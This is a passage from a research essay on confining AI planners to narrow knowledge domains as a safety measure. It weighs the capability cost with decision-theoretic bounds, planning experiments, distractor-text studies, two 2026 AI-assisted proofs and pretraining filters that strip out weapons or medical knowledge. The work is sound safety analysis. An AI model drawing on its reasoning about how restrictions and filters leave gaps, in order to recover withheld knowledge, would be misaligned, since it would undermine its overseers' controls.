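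A planner with the wrong odds can lose more than either bound. If mussels cause nine blockages in ten and the planner has never heard of them, the expected distance is still 0.18, but with suitable payoffs the planner could lose up to 0.9. The bounds also grow with the stakes. If the worst outcome is a poisoned reservoir that the operators rate a thousand times worse than a lost summer, both bounds are about a thousand times larger, and even a fact that carries very little information could be worth having.

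### Long projects

A small loss on each decision can add up over a long project. Suppose a project has n steps, and each step needs an outside fact with probability p. The confined planner finds a workaround for a share r of those needs, and the project fails if it ever can't. The share of projects that it finishes is

(1 − p(1 − r))^n

If each of 50 steps has a 2% chance of requiring outside knowledge and the planner has no workarounds, its chance of finishing is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If it can work around nine in ten of these needs, the chance rises to 0.998^50, or about 90%. With the same workarounds, it would finish only about 37% of 500-step projects, so longer projects require more workarounds or a domain boundary that excludes less of what the planner needs.

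These figures leave out failures that an unrestricted planner would have too. If an unrestricted planner needs the same facts but recalls only half of them in time, it finishes 0.99^50, or about 61%, of the 50-step projects without workarounds. The capability loss is then about 24 percentage points instead of 64.

The formula also assumes that needs arise independently at each step, which may not be true of real projects. A 2% chance at each of 50 steps means one need per project on average. If one project in ten has ten needs and the rest have none, the average is the same, but a confined planner without workarounds finishes 90% of its projects. Such clustering is plausible, since a project that involves ecology once is likely to involve it again. Clustering would also make it easier to predict which projects will fail, so the operators could give those to another planner.

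### When extra knowledge costs time

Good's theorem assumes that thinking takes no time or computation. For a real planner, each extra fact can add actions to consider. A planner that exhaustively searches sequences of six actions, with ten options at each step, has a million sequences to check. If more knowledge doubles the options to twenty, it has 64 million, because the doubling applies at all six steps. Before the planner can ignore the new actions, it has to work out that they don't matter.

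Kumar and colleagues measured how much irrelevant objects slow planning in a simulated playroom where a planner had to frighten a toy monkey. When they added light switches and buttons that made no difference to the task, planning time without pruning rose from 8.4 to 38.7 seconds. With their pruning algorithm, it stayed between 6.9 and 8.5 seconds.

That algorithm needs rules it can analyse. In *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network on 40 small problems in each domain to predict which objects a plan would need. The planner first works only with the objects that score above a threshold. The method then checks the resulting plan against the full problem. If planning or checking fails, it lowers the threshold and tries again with more objects.

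The results depend on how much of the problem is irrelevant. The table shows planning times in seconds, including the time spent deciding what to remove.

| Source | Task | Everything included | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Dyeing wool in Minecraft | 168 | 5 |
| Kumar and colleagues | A satellite scheduling problem | 689 | 105 |
| Kumar and colleagues | A driver and delivery problem | 10.6 | 13.4 |
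| Silver and colleagues | Gripper (a robot carrying objects) | 24.5 | 0.5 |
| Silver and colleagues | Tower of Hanoi | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Silver and colleagues | Triangle Tireworld (driving with a risk of flat tyres) | 24.6 | 4.4 |

In the Tower of Hanoi every disc matters, so the planner had nothing to gain from ignoring any. In Triangle Tireworld the planner became faster but failed to solve 8% of problems within the two-minute limit, up from 1%. The largest gain came in a simulated kitchen with about a thousand objects, where a robot arm had to move a can to the stove and then to the sink. The ordinary planner never finished within two minutes, while the version that had learned which objects matter took two seconds. Both teams chose or modified problems to contain plenty of irrelevant material, so these speed-ups don't show how much a typical planner would gain.

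Ignorance helps a planner only if what it ignores is well chosen. When Silver and colleagues replaced the network's scores with random numbers, so that the planner ignored things at random, planning in a block-stacking domain took 50 seconds, compared with 7 for the planner that considered everything.

The planner in these experiments also differs from a confined one because it has a full model of the world and sets part of it aside for one task. In one example from Silver and colleagues, a robot has to put block B on block D. The first plan considers only those two blocks and fails when checked against the full model, because block A is on top of B. The method then brings A back in. A confined planner whose model has no block A can't do this, since it has no fuller model to check the plan against. Silver and colleagues leave to future work the study of open domains, where the planner doesn't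 know in advance which objects exist.

Recovering from a bad guess has drawbacks too. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) notes that each failed attempt takes time and that the method needs a newly trained network for each domain. Even so, a planner that can restore what it set aside gets most of the speed of a narrow one and can still recover when the boundary turns out to be wrong.

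### Treating different situations as the same

A planner can also save effort by treating similar situations as one, which researchers call state abstraction. Missing knowledge unintentionally has the same effect. A planner with no concept of mussels treats a pipe full of mussels the same as one full of scale.

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, work out how much this can cost. Their planner moves between states and collects a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is below 1. Suppose the planner merges two states only if every action has nearly the same long-run value in both, within a margin ε. The plan that it finds then falls short of the best one by at most

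2ε / (1 − γ)²

With γ at 0.95, the value used in their experiments, the highest possible total is 20 and the bound is 800ε. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 0.025, when the states are very nearly interchangeable. Plan B succeeds with probability 0.95 in one pipe and 0.45 in the other, so ε is 0.5, far above that threshold. For a single decision, γ is zero and the bound on the lost probability of success is 1.

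How quickly performance declines depends on the task. In a grid where the reward lies at the top and only upward moves matter, the planner could merge all the squares in each row and lose nothing, however wide the grid. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, performance fell smoothly as Abel and colleagues merged more of them, because many different plans were nearly as good as the best. In a taxi problem, performance held up until ε passed about 0.02 and then collapsed. The taxi earns its reward only by delivering its passengers, so it earns nothing once the planner loses a distinction needed to deliver them. A confined planner may fail just as suddenly if its task has only one route to success. Tests that withhold a little knowledge would then be a poor guide to the effect of withholding slightly more.

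Abel and colleagues first solved the full problem to find out which states they could merge. Designers of a confined planner normally can't do that, because if they could, they wouldn't need a planner. Comparing states by their immediate rewards and transition probabilities doesn't require a full solution, but it gives a much weaker guarantee. With 100 states and γ at 0.95, that guarantee is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.000013.

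### Irrelevant text and language models

Irrelevant text in a prompt can lower a language model's accuracy, even though the model doesn't have to search through a list of actions. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) describes a test that adds irrelevant statements to math word problems. On problems with five reasoning steps, Grok-3-Beta got 43% of the steps right with one irrelevant statement and 19% with fifteen. Errors rose roughly as a power of the number of irrelevant statements, and the exponent was larger for problems with more steps.

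Irrelevant text tends to do more damage when it looks relevant. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on eleven sets of problems covering reasoning, document search, tool use and alignment. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 on the plain problems, 70.8 when a random document came with each one, and 48.0 when the added text resembled the question but didn't help to answer it. Giving models tools such as document search raised their scores on the plain problems but lowered them on the problems with distractors, partly because the models relied on whatever the tools returned. If the water plant's problem is scale, an article about mussels in a similar lake could mislead a planner in the same way.

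*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered one model's scores on factual questions by 30–40%, and that training on questions with such documents attached reduced the drop to 10%.

Irrelevant text hardly lowers the average scores of some newer models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average score on each benchmark changed by at most 0.9 percentage points. But individual answers changed in both directions, and the gains mostly cancelled out the losses. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 12 points for GPT-5.5 and by 53 points for Mistral Large 3. The affected questions differed from model to model, so nobody could identify them in advance from the questions alone. A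 stable average therefore gives little assurance that a planner will get a particular critical step right.

All four studies concern text in the prompt. They give designers a reason to keep an ecology manual out of the prompt until the planner needs it, but they don't show that a model reasons worse about pipes because its training included ecology. Knowledge stored in the weights takes up no room in the prompt, so the prompt can still be short and relevant.

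### Can breadth hurt a model from within?

A theoretical result from 2026 bears on knowledge in the weights. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats a language model as something that distinguishes some states of the world and merges others. Merging makes the model's predictions worse by exactly

I(Y; W | C, X)

where Y is the next token, W the state of the world, C the text so far and X what the model's internal coding preserves of W. This is the information about the next token that the model lost by merging states, measured as extra prediction error. Suppose the next word is the diagnosis for the blocked pipe, mussels are the cause one time in ten and the text so far gives no clue. A model that merges the two cases then pays the same 0.325 nats as in the earlier calculation. If only one word in a million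 depends on the distinction, though, its average error rises by less than a millionth of a nat, which a test on general text would not detect.

Dalla Riva then compares a generalist with specialists. Excess error can't be negative, so a generalist that averages zero excess error over an even mixture of tasks has zero on each one. It therefore matches every specialist at that specialist's own task. A specialist that merges two states that another task distinguishes must do worse than the generalist at that other task.

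This theorem implies that breadth needn't hurt, but not that breadth helps, since a specialist can also have no excess error on its own task. In that case, confining the model to its task sacrifices no capability. The theorem's condition is very strict. A generalist with an average excess of 0.01 nats over a hundred tasks might have all of it on one task, where the excess would be a full nat. The theorem also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of the distinctions it preserves, and it doesn't establish whether ordinary training produces such a model. Dalla Riva's experiments use very small models, in which every relevant quantity can be measured.

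*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues instead that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will not match a protein-folding specialist at proteins unless it develops specialised internal parts. One reason is negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a model worse at another. The other is the "no free lunch" result that no method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem, so a method has to exploit the structure of particular problems. The second reason is weak here because the tasks people care about are a tiny, unusual selection of all possible problems and may share a good deal of structure.

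Limited capacity is a better reason to expect an advantage from narrowness, and Dalla Riva's mathematics shows how it could arise. Suppose that each distinction a model keeps carries a penalty, with a strength β, in proportion to the information needed to record it. Keeping two groups of states apart is then worthwhile only if

average gain in prediction > β × h(λ)

where λ is the first group's share of the cases and h(λ) is the entropy of the split, again 0.325 nats for one in ten. If the two groups lead to completely different words in a fraction f of contexts and to the same words in all others, the average gain is f × h(λ). The condition is then simply that f exceeds β.

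The difference between mussels and scale might matter in one context in a million in general text, but in one in a thousand in a water company's records. If β lies between those values, a model trained on the records keeps the distinction and a model trained on general text drops it. The narrow model is better at its own task because it uses its capacity for that task. Dalla Riva presents the penalty as a model of pressure towards simplicity, not as the objective that real training follows, so the size of β in practice is unknown. The advantage also depends on the records mentioning mussels. If the designers had classed every such passage as ecology and removed it, f would be zero and the confined model would drop the distinction however much capacity it had.

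## How much do hard problems draw on knowledge from outside their field?

The average loss from confinement depends heavily on q, the share of hard problems whose best solution uses an outside fact, and q can't be derived from theory. Mathematics is a good place to look for evidence, because a written proof shows which earlier results it relies on. Two proofs from 2026 used tools from several subfields to settle famous questions. One disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, and the other established the Riemann hypothesis in November. Studies of human problem solvers cover far more problems, but in less detail.

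### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a shrunken grid does better. In a grid with spacing 1, every point away from the edges has twelve others at distance 5, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns these into unit distances and raises the total to about 6n. With a well-chosen larger circle, the number of pairs reaches

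n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. Since log log n grows without limit, the extra term in the exponent fades towards zero. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this weakness, so that the exponent always falls back towards 1 as n grows. The best upper bound, from 1984, is far higher, at roughly n^(4/3), but according to OpenAI (2026), most mathematicians believed for decades that square grids were essentially the best possible.

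An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances.

The construction starts from the reason grids work. Grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two factors among the Gaussian integers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 always gives a grid point at distance √65 from the origin. There are two choices for each prime, and quarter turns give four versions of each result, so the circle of radius √65 passes through 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 grid points. Each further prime that splits doubles this number. But larger primes make the circle larger, which requires a larger grid, so the advantage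 fades.

The model replaced the Gaussian integers with richer systems from algebraic number theory, which studies factorisation in extensions of the ordinary whole numbers. Each system belongs to a number field, and each field has a degree, the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one element. The field behind the Gaussian integers has degree 2. In a field of high degree, a single small prime can split into many factors. Erdős used more and more primes in one fixed field, whereas the new construction uses the same primes in fields of increasing degree.

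*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that uses only the prime 101. In a field of degree 2f, this prime splits into f pairs of factors. The field's counterpart of the whole numbers, suitably scaled, forms a lattice in a space with f complex coordinates. The proof takes the lattice points inside a bounded region and projects them onto one of these coordinates, which is a plane. In the type of field the proof uses, an element of length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. Adding such an element to a lattice point moves it exactly one unit in every coordinate, including the plane, so the point often stays inside the region. The number of points and the number of these unit steps both grow exponentially with f, which keeps the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

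For this to work, the field's discriminant, which determines how sparse the lattice is, must grow at most exponentially with the degree. Number theorists already knew that the fields in an infinite class field tower, an endless sequence in which each field contains the one before, meet this limit. Golod and Shafarevich proved that a tower is infinite if its symmetry group, with d generators and r relations among them, satisfies r ≤ d²/4. In the simplified proof, the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 give a group with d = 5. Requiring 101 to split in every field adds one relation and brings r to at most 6. Since 5²/4 is 6.25, the tower is infinite.

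The simplified proof gives a δ of about 6 × 10^(−38). Sawin (2026), in *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, sharpened every step and raised δ to 0.014. This is still small, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until n is about 10^71. But unlike the grid's gain in the exponent, it doesn't shrink as n grows.

### Why mathematicians had missed it

OpenAI was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of questions from Erdős. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. The model used tools that were familiar to algebraic number theorists, but their use in plane geometry was surprising. In his paper with colleagues, Noga Alon judges that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

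Thomas Bloom lists what a person would have needed to find the construction. A good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem and try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it. They would also have had to think it worth generalising the grid to other number fields, and know enough class field theory to see that existing results would complete the proof. Only the last requirement is purely about outside knowledge. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little but had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture.

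Will Sawin explains why even a number theorist might have given up. The natural generalisation is to pick one richer field and let the circle grow as Erdős did. This gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, who knew the number theory, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but that seemed frightening to work with and often fails in other problems.

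Tsimerman's attempt shows that having the outside knowledge isn't enough to solve the problem. This fits the earlier point that an unrestricted planner gains only when it retrieves a fact and sees how to use it. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts like the paper's contributors would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together and asked them to look for one. Nobody had a particular reason to do so. Daniel Litt suspects that mathematics has missed some good results because of incentives to specialise.

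A planner limited to combinatorial geometry might have had the patience and the willingness to doubt Erdős, but it would have had to develop class field theory for itself. Gowers suggests a measure of difficulty that helps to show what this involves. Suppose experts could reconstruct a proof in time t if someone gave them a hint of k bits. Without the hint, they could try every possible one, so the difficulty is roughly

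2^k + t

Gowers guesses that the hints needed here are fairly short, because many of the ideas were already in the literature and the experts could look them up. The length of a hint therefore depends on what the experts know. As an invented example, suppose number theorists needed a 10-bit hint and geometers who had never encountered class field theory needed 30 bits. The number theorists would have about a thousand possibilities to try, and the geometers about a billion. Missing knowledge could thus slow a planner by a factor of a million on a problem it could still solve in principle.

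### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, states that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which implies that the prime numbers are about as evenly distributed as they could be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof discovered with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

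The argument comes from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar result for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have. It builds an auxiliary polynomial that is zero at every solution, along with several of its derivatives, so that each solution counts as a repeated zero. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so if every solution counts m times, there can be at most D/m solutions.

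Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so this method doesn't carry over directly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge used a chain of transformations instead and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The transformations are theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift replaces one extra repetition in Stepanov's argument. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, counting primes up to x takes chains of about √x lifts, or about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

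The same guide lists Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory among the proof's other tools. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes an explanation by the number theorist Michael Rubinstein that also connects the primes to elliptic curves. All of these belong to number theory in the broad sense, but few people are expert in every one. Alpöge admitted to having little mastery of some of the theory Claude used. A planner trained only in the classical analysis of prime numbers would lack several of these tools, and as with long projects, lacking just one could block this route.

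It isn't yet clear how much of the proof is new. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March, in an interview that Understanding AI quotes, that the problem would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. An OpenAI model had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October. Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that this earlier proof found hidden connections between old concepts rather than introducing new ones. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that, at first glance, the November proof has completely different ingredients. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to tell how much of it relies on existing techniques.

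If Claude mainly combined existing theories, the proof is evidence that a planner benefits from having those theories in its training. If Claude invented important concepts, a planner confined to narrower training might also invent some of what it lacks, which would increase r, the share of cases in which it finds a substitute.

### How wide the domain is

Both proofs draw on more than one subfield of mathematics, but neither uses anything from outside mathematics. The unit distance problem therefore adds to q for a planner confined to combinatorial geometry, because the only known disproof depends on results from outside that subfield. It adds nothing to q for a planner confined to mathematics, which has all the results the disproof needs, even though that planner is also narrow compared with a general-purpose model.

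A wide domain can still exclude most of the knowledge that worries safety researchers. Kumar and Garrabrant were concerned about models of human psychology, and a mathematics-only planner needs class field theory but no psychology. Number theory does carry some risk, because it also underlies widely used encryption and might help someone break into a secure system. Still, designers who withhold knowledge of people from a planner gain little safety by also withholding knowledge of number fields.

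The same reasoning applies to the water-treatment plant. Knowledge of mussels is outside hydraulics and water chemistry but within natural science. If the designers had trained the planner on all of natural science, it would have known about mussel larvae and still have had no training in politics or persuasion. But the plant is in an open domain, so other problems could have causes outside natural science. If the pumps overheat because a change in electricity prices has altered when they run, a planner that knows all of natural science may still miss the explanation.

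The content of a proof also doesn't show what training a model needed to find it. OpenAI's model was general-purpose, and its skill at following long arguments or persisting with an unpromising idea may have come partly from text about other subjects. Specialist provers, which train mainly on mathematics, are better evidence of what training is needed.

### Outsiders and unusual combinations

Companies sometimes offer prizes for solutions to research problems that their own laboratories have failed to solve. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 such problems that attracted more than 12,000 scientists. The companies judged submissions without knowing who had sent them. Solvers were more likely to win the further the problem lay from their own field of expertise. An earlier analysis of the same problems, *The Value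 of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* by Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007), found that outside solvers had solved 49 of them, or just under 30%.

These results suggest that q can be high, but only for a particular kind of problem. The companies' own specialists had already tried and failed, so most problems that ordinary methods could solve never reached the outsiders. The solvers also chose which problems to attempt. A crystallographer who enters a toxicology contest has probably noticed something that makes the effort worthwhile, while thousands of others noticed nothing and didn't enter. The outsiders' wins therefore show that some knowledge from outside the field is useful, but not that a typical piece of it would help.

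Studies of published papers avoid part of this problem because they include routine work. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) examined which pairs of journals were cited together in 17.9 million papers. They compared how often each pair appeared with how often it would appear if citations were shuffled at random. A paper counted as conventional if its typical pair was common, and as novel if its most unusual pairs were rare. About 9% of papers with both qualities ranked in the top 5% by citations, compared with between 5% and 6% of papers with only one and about 2% of those with neither.

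The most successful papers mostly combined familiar sources and added a few unexpected ones, but most of the unusual papers weren't hits. If the same is true of planning, a planner needs thorough knowledge of its own field and only occasional access to others.

Shi and Evans (2023) found a stronger role for distant fields in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact and emerge with scientific outsiders from distant disciplines*. They trained a model on tens of millions of papers and patents to predict which topics would appear together and which journals a paper would cite together. The less probable a paper's combinations were under the model, the more likely the paper was to reach the top 10% by citations. These improbable combinations came most often from researchers in one field who published a solution for readers in a distant one, and less often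 from teams whose members had varied backgrounds.

But both studies measure attention from other scientists, and a paper can attract citations because its combination is striking. They don't show whether someone could have solved the same problem using only knowledge from inside the field.

In design work, nearby knowledge appears to be more useful than distant knowledge. Chan, Dow and Schunn (2015), in *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources of inspiration?*, studied hundreds of ideas submitted to twelve challenges on a public innovation website. Contributors recorded which earlier examples had inspired them, and the researchers used text analysis to measure how far each example was from the challenge. Experts were more likely to shortlist ideas that cited sources than ideas that didn't. But close sources were associated with more success than distant ones,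 and this held across different challenges.

The finding is compatible with the success of outsiders in prize contests. Close sources are more likely to help with a new challenge, when nobody has yet tried the obvious ideas. By the time a company's laboratory gives up on a problem, its specialists have already tried most of the ideas from close sources. Even the unit distance proof drew on a fairly close field, since Erdős's original grid already used the arithmetic of Gaussian integers. Designers who can widen a domain should therefore start with adjacent subjects, especially for routine work, and expect more distant subjects to help mainly with problems that everyone else has failed to solve.

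### Removing general knowledge

Some of the knowledge people bring to a problem belongs to no academic subject. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much this knowledge matters by changing the appearance of a simple game. In the original, players climb ladders, avoid spikes and enemies, and collect a key that opens a door. The researchers made versions that worked the same way but hid the visual clues. A ladder might no longer look like something to climb, or platforms that looked identical in the original might have different textures.

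People finished the original game in about two minutes, but needed more than twenty with enough of the clues removed. Players relied most on general expectations, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike, and less on knowing what a particular object was.

This experiment is closer to a test of confinement than the studies of papers are, because it compares the same task with and without usable background knowledge. Without that knowledge, people took more than ten times as long, though they could still complete the task by trial and error. This suggests that designers should worry most about losing knowledge so basic that no list of subjects mentions it. A filter that removes biology from training data might also remove many ordinary descriptions of objects, causes and change over time.

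The comparison is limited because the players still had their normal expectations, which could mislead them in the altered game. A planner that never acquired those expectations might do better than a confused person, or it might do worse because it had nothing to start from.

### Surprising cases are easier to notice

The two proofs from 2026, like the examples of Mendel and the atom, attract attention partly because their connections are surprising. The problems are also unusual. A question stays open for eighty years partly because the experts' own methods don't settle it, so solutions that draw on another field are probably much more common among famous open problems than among hard problems in general.

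Reports of AI successes are also selective. Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, repeats a rumour that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to obtain ten solutions. If that is roughly right, a model with broad knowledge failed on 98% of them, and nobody knows how many of the unsolved problems also needed a connection between fields. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. As the newsletter thezvi notes, people had named it in advance as a test of advanced AI, so it wasn't picked afterwards for having been easy for a model. But people chose it for its fame and difficulty, so it is a poor guide to ordinary problems.

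A larger batch of results would give a better estimate of q. Quanta Magazine counted 377 results in OpenAI's October announcement. Mathematicians could classify each proof by the subfields it uses and compare them with the subfield of the question. The batch would still leave out the problems the model failed to solve, but it would include many solutions that nobody found surprising.

A problem solved with outside knowledge may also be solvable without it. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin separately proved the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out, using complex analysis, the calculus of complex numbers. Many mathematicians thought those methods were essential, but half a century later Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a proof that avoids them. A planner without complex analysis could therefore have proved the theorem, though the delay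 suggests that such a proof may be much harder to find.

The new proofs may also need less than they now use. Alpöge has suggested that much of the material in the Riemann proof could be unnecessary, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). But a shorter proof doesn't necessarily use fewer subjects. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from one remaining estimate, without proving that estimate, which still involves repeated theta lifts.

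### The missing experiment

To find out whether the outside knowledge was necessary, researchers would have to train a model without it and give that model the same problem. For the unit distance conjecture, they could train two models with the same design and amount of compute, but leave algebraic number theory out of one model's training data. Both models would then attempt the problem many times, with the same instructions and no search engine. If the model trained without algebraic number theory failed, the researchers would allow it longer attempts or more of them, and record how much extra compute it needed to match the other model's success rate.

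OpenAI has already done part of this. After checking the proof, it measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation for answering. The same measurement is still needed for a model that never learned the number theory. Plotting both sets of results would give two curves, and the distance between them would be the slowdown from confinement on this problem.

Discussions of the disproof are now widespread, and a single summary could reveal the answer to either model, so the researchers would have to use training data from before May 2026 or remove every later mention. They would also need a third model trained without some unrelated subfield of similar size, such as the theory of fluid equations. If that model did as badly as the one trained without number theory, the cause would be the loss of mathematical text in general rather than of number theory in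 particular.

Repeated failure would be hard to interpret. If a confined model fails in 1,000 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The model could in principle derive the missing theorems itself, so no finite number of failures would prove that it never will. The researchers could learn more by giving it hints of the kind Gowers describes. One hint would be to look for a counterexample. A later one, which Sawin supplied, is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. If the model succeeds after a general hint, it mainly lacked an idea of where to look. If it fails even with Sawin's hint but succeeds once someone states the Golod–Shafarevich theorem, it lacked the theorem.

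A single problem would still provide little evidence about q. The experiment would need a set of problems chosen before anyone knew their solutions, including ones that later turned out to have solutions within the field. Training frontier models would be very expensive, but researchers could begin with smaller models and easier theorems, as long as the unrestricted model can solve some of them. If neither model can solve a problem, the comparison would show no loss of capability, however much the missing subject mattered.

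## What does a language model lose when a subject is left out of its training?

Several teams have run simpler versions of this experiment, leaving out medicine, biology or weapons. The harm from confinement is whatever ability the model loses in the subjects left in its training data. So far, that loss has been small or undetectable in subjects far from the missing one but clear in closely related ones.

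### Removing whole documents

A document filter uses a classifier trained on example documents, some about the withheld subject and some not. Researchers drop every document that scores above a chosen threshold, then train a model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more text about the subject, but also more text about other things.

*Deep Ignorance* found no overall loss on retained subjects after knowledge related to biological weapons was withheld from models with 6.9 billion parameters. The tests included 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from law to physics, as well as questions about everyday physical objects and predicting the end of a passage. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words such as "pathogen", more than 8% of all documents. Shilov and colleagues report that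 only 44% of the material this approach flagged was hazardous, so the filter also removed much harmless text, with no visible effect on the models' scores. *Deep Ignorance* still cautions that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or natural science. The mathematics scores rose at some filtering thresholds and fell at others, so a small loss there could have gone unnoticed. When the filter was too aggressive, performance fell most in chemistry and biology.

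This was a mild test of confinement, though. On multiple-choice questions about weapons, where guessing scores 25%, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. The unfiltered model knew little about the subject, and the filtered one kept two-thirds of that small advantage over guessing. Removing the subject more completely might have hurt performance more in other areas.

Both teams trained the filtered model on as much text as the unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues replaced the removed text with text from a larger pool, and *Deep Ignorance* used some of the remaining text twice. Filtering can therefore help a model on the retained subjects, which make up more of its training.

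That benefit depends on having enough text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text, not whole subjects, and finds that training on unfiltered text can work best when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. A developer that has already used most of the available text may have nothing equally useful to replace the documents it removes.

### Removing single tokens

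Token filtering needs a label for every token (a word or word fragment) in the training data. Rathi and Radford started with an existing language model and a tool that separates its internal activity into thousands of features. They selected 600 features that respond to medical text and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of these features, so that it would cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

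Labelling the entire training set this way would have cost too much, so the researchers labelled a sample and used it to train a small classifier. The classifier labels each token using the words on both sides of it, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing.

Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, showed no noticeable drop on multiple-choice questions in the humanities or in sciences other than biology and medicine. Biology scores fell slightly. Models trained with document filtering did about as well on these retained subjects. Token filtering caused the 7,000-fold slowdown on medicine, while document filtering caused a slowdown of only about 30-fold. Token filtering therefore removed medicine far more thoroughly, with almost no extra loss on multiple-choice questions in the retained subjects.

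Rathi and Radford also trained models of 521 million parameters with many different filtering thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At any level of medical ignorance, token filtering damaged the models' knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. But the more tokens they removed, the worse the models became at predicting text of every kind. Designers who want a planner to know almost no medicine therefore have to accept some loss in biology, which a finer filter can reduce but not eliminate.

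### Converting a rise in loss into a slowdown

Multiple-choice scores can miss small changes, because a model can become less sure of an answer and still choose it. The model's loss shows these changes, but a rise of 0.1 is hard to interpret until researchers convert it into a slowdown.

Suppose, in an invented case, that unrestricted models follow the curve

L(C) = 3·C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute, measured so that one unit brings the loss to 3.00. A confined model trained with one unit reaches only 3.10. An unrestricted model would have the same loss after using

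C = (3.00/3.10)^20 ≈ 0.52

units, since 1/0.05 is 20. The confined model performs like an unrestricted one with 52% of its compute, which is a slowdown of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. A rise of just over 3% in the loss has wasted almost half the compute.

The same rise in loss means a larger slowdown when the loss is lower. On this curve, a rise from 2.50 to 2.60 is a slowdown of about 2.2. If confinement raises the loss on a retained subject by a fixed amount at every model size, the slowdown will grow as models improve.

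The slowdown grows much faster if confinement also changes the exponent. Suppose unrestricted models follow A·C^(−α) and confined ones A′·C^(−α′). Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = (A′/A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − α′/α)

With α at 0.05 and α′ at 0.04, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the slowdown by about 2.5. Rathi and Radford found smaller exponents on medicine in their filtered models, which is why the slowdown on medicine increased with model size. If the exponents for a subject are equal, the slowdown stays constant.

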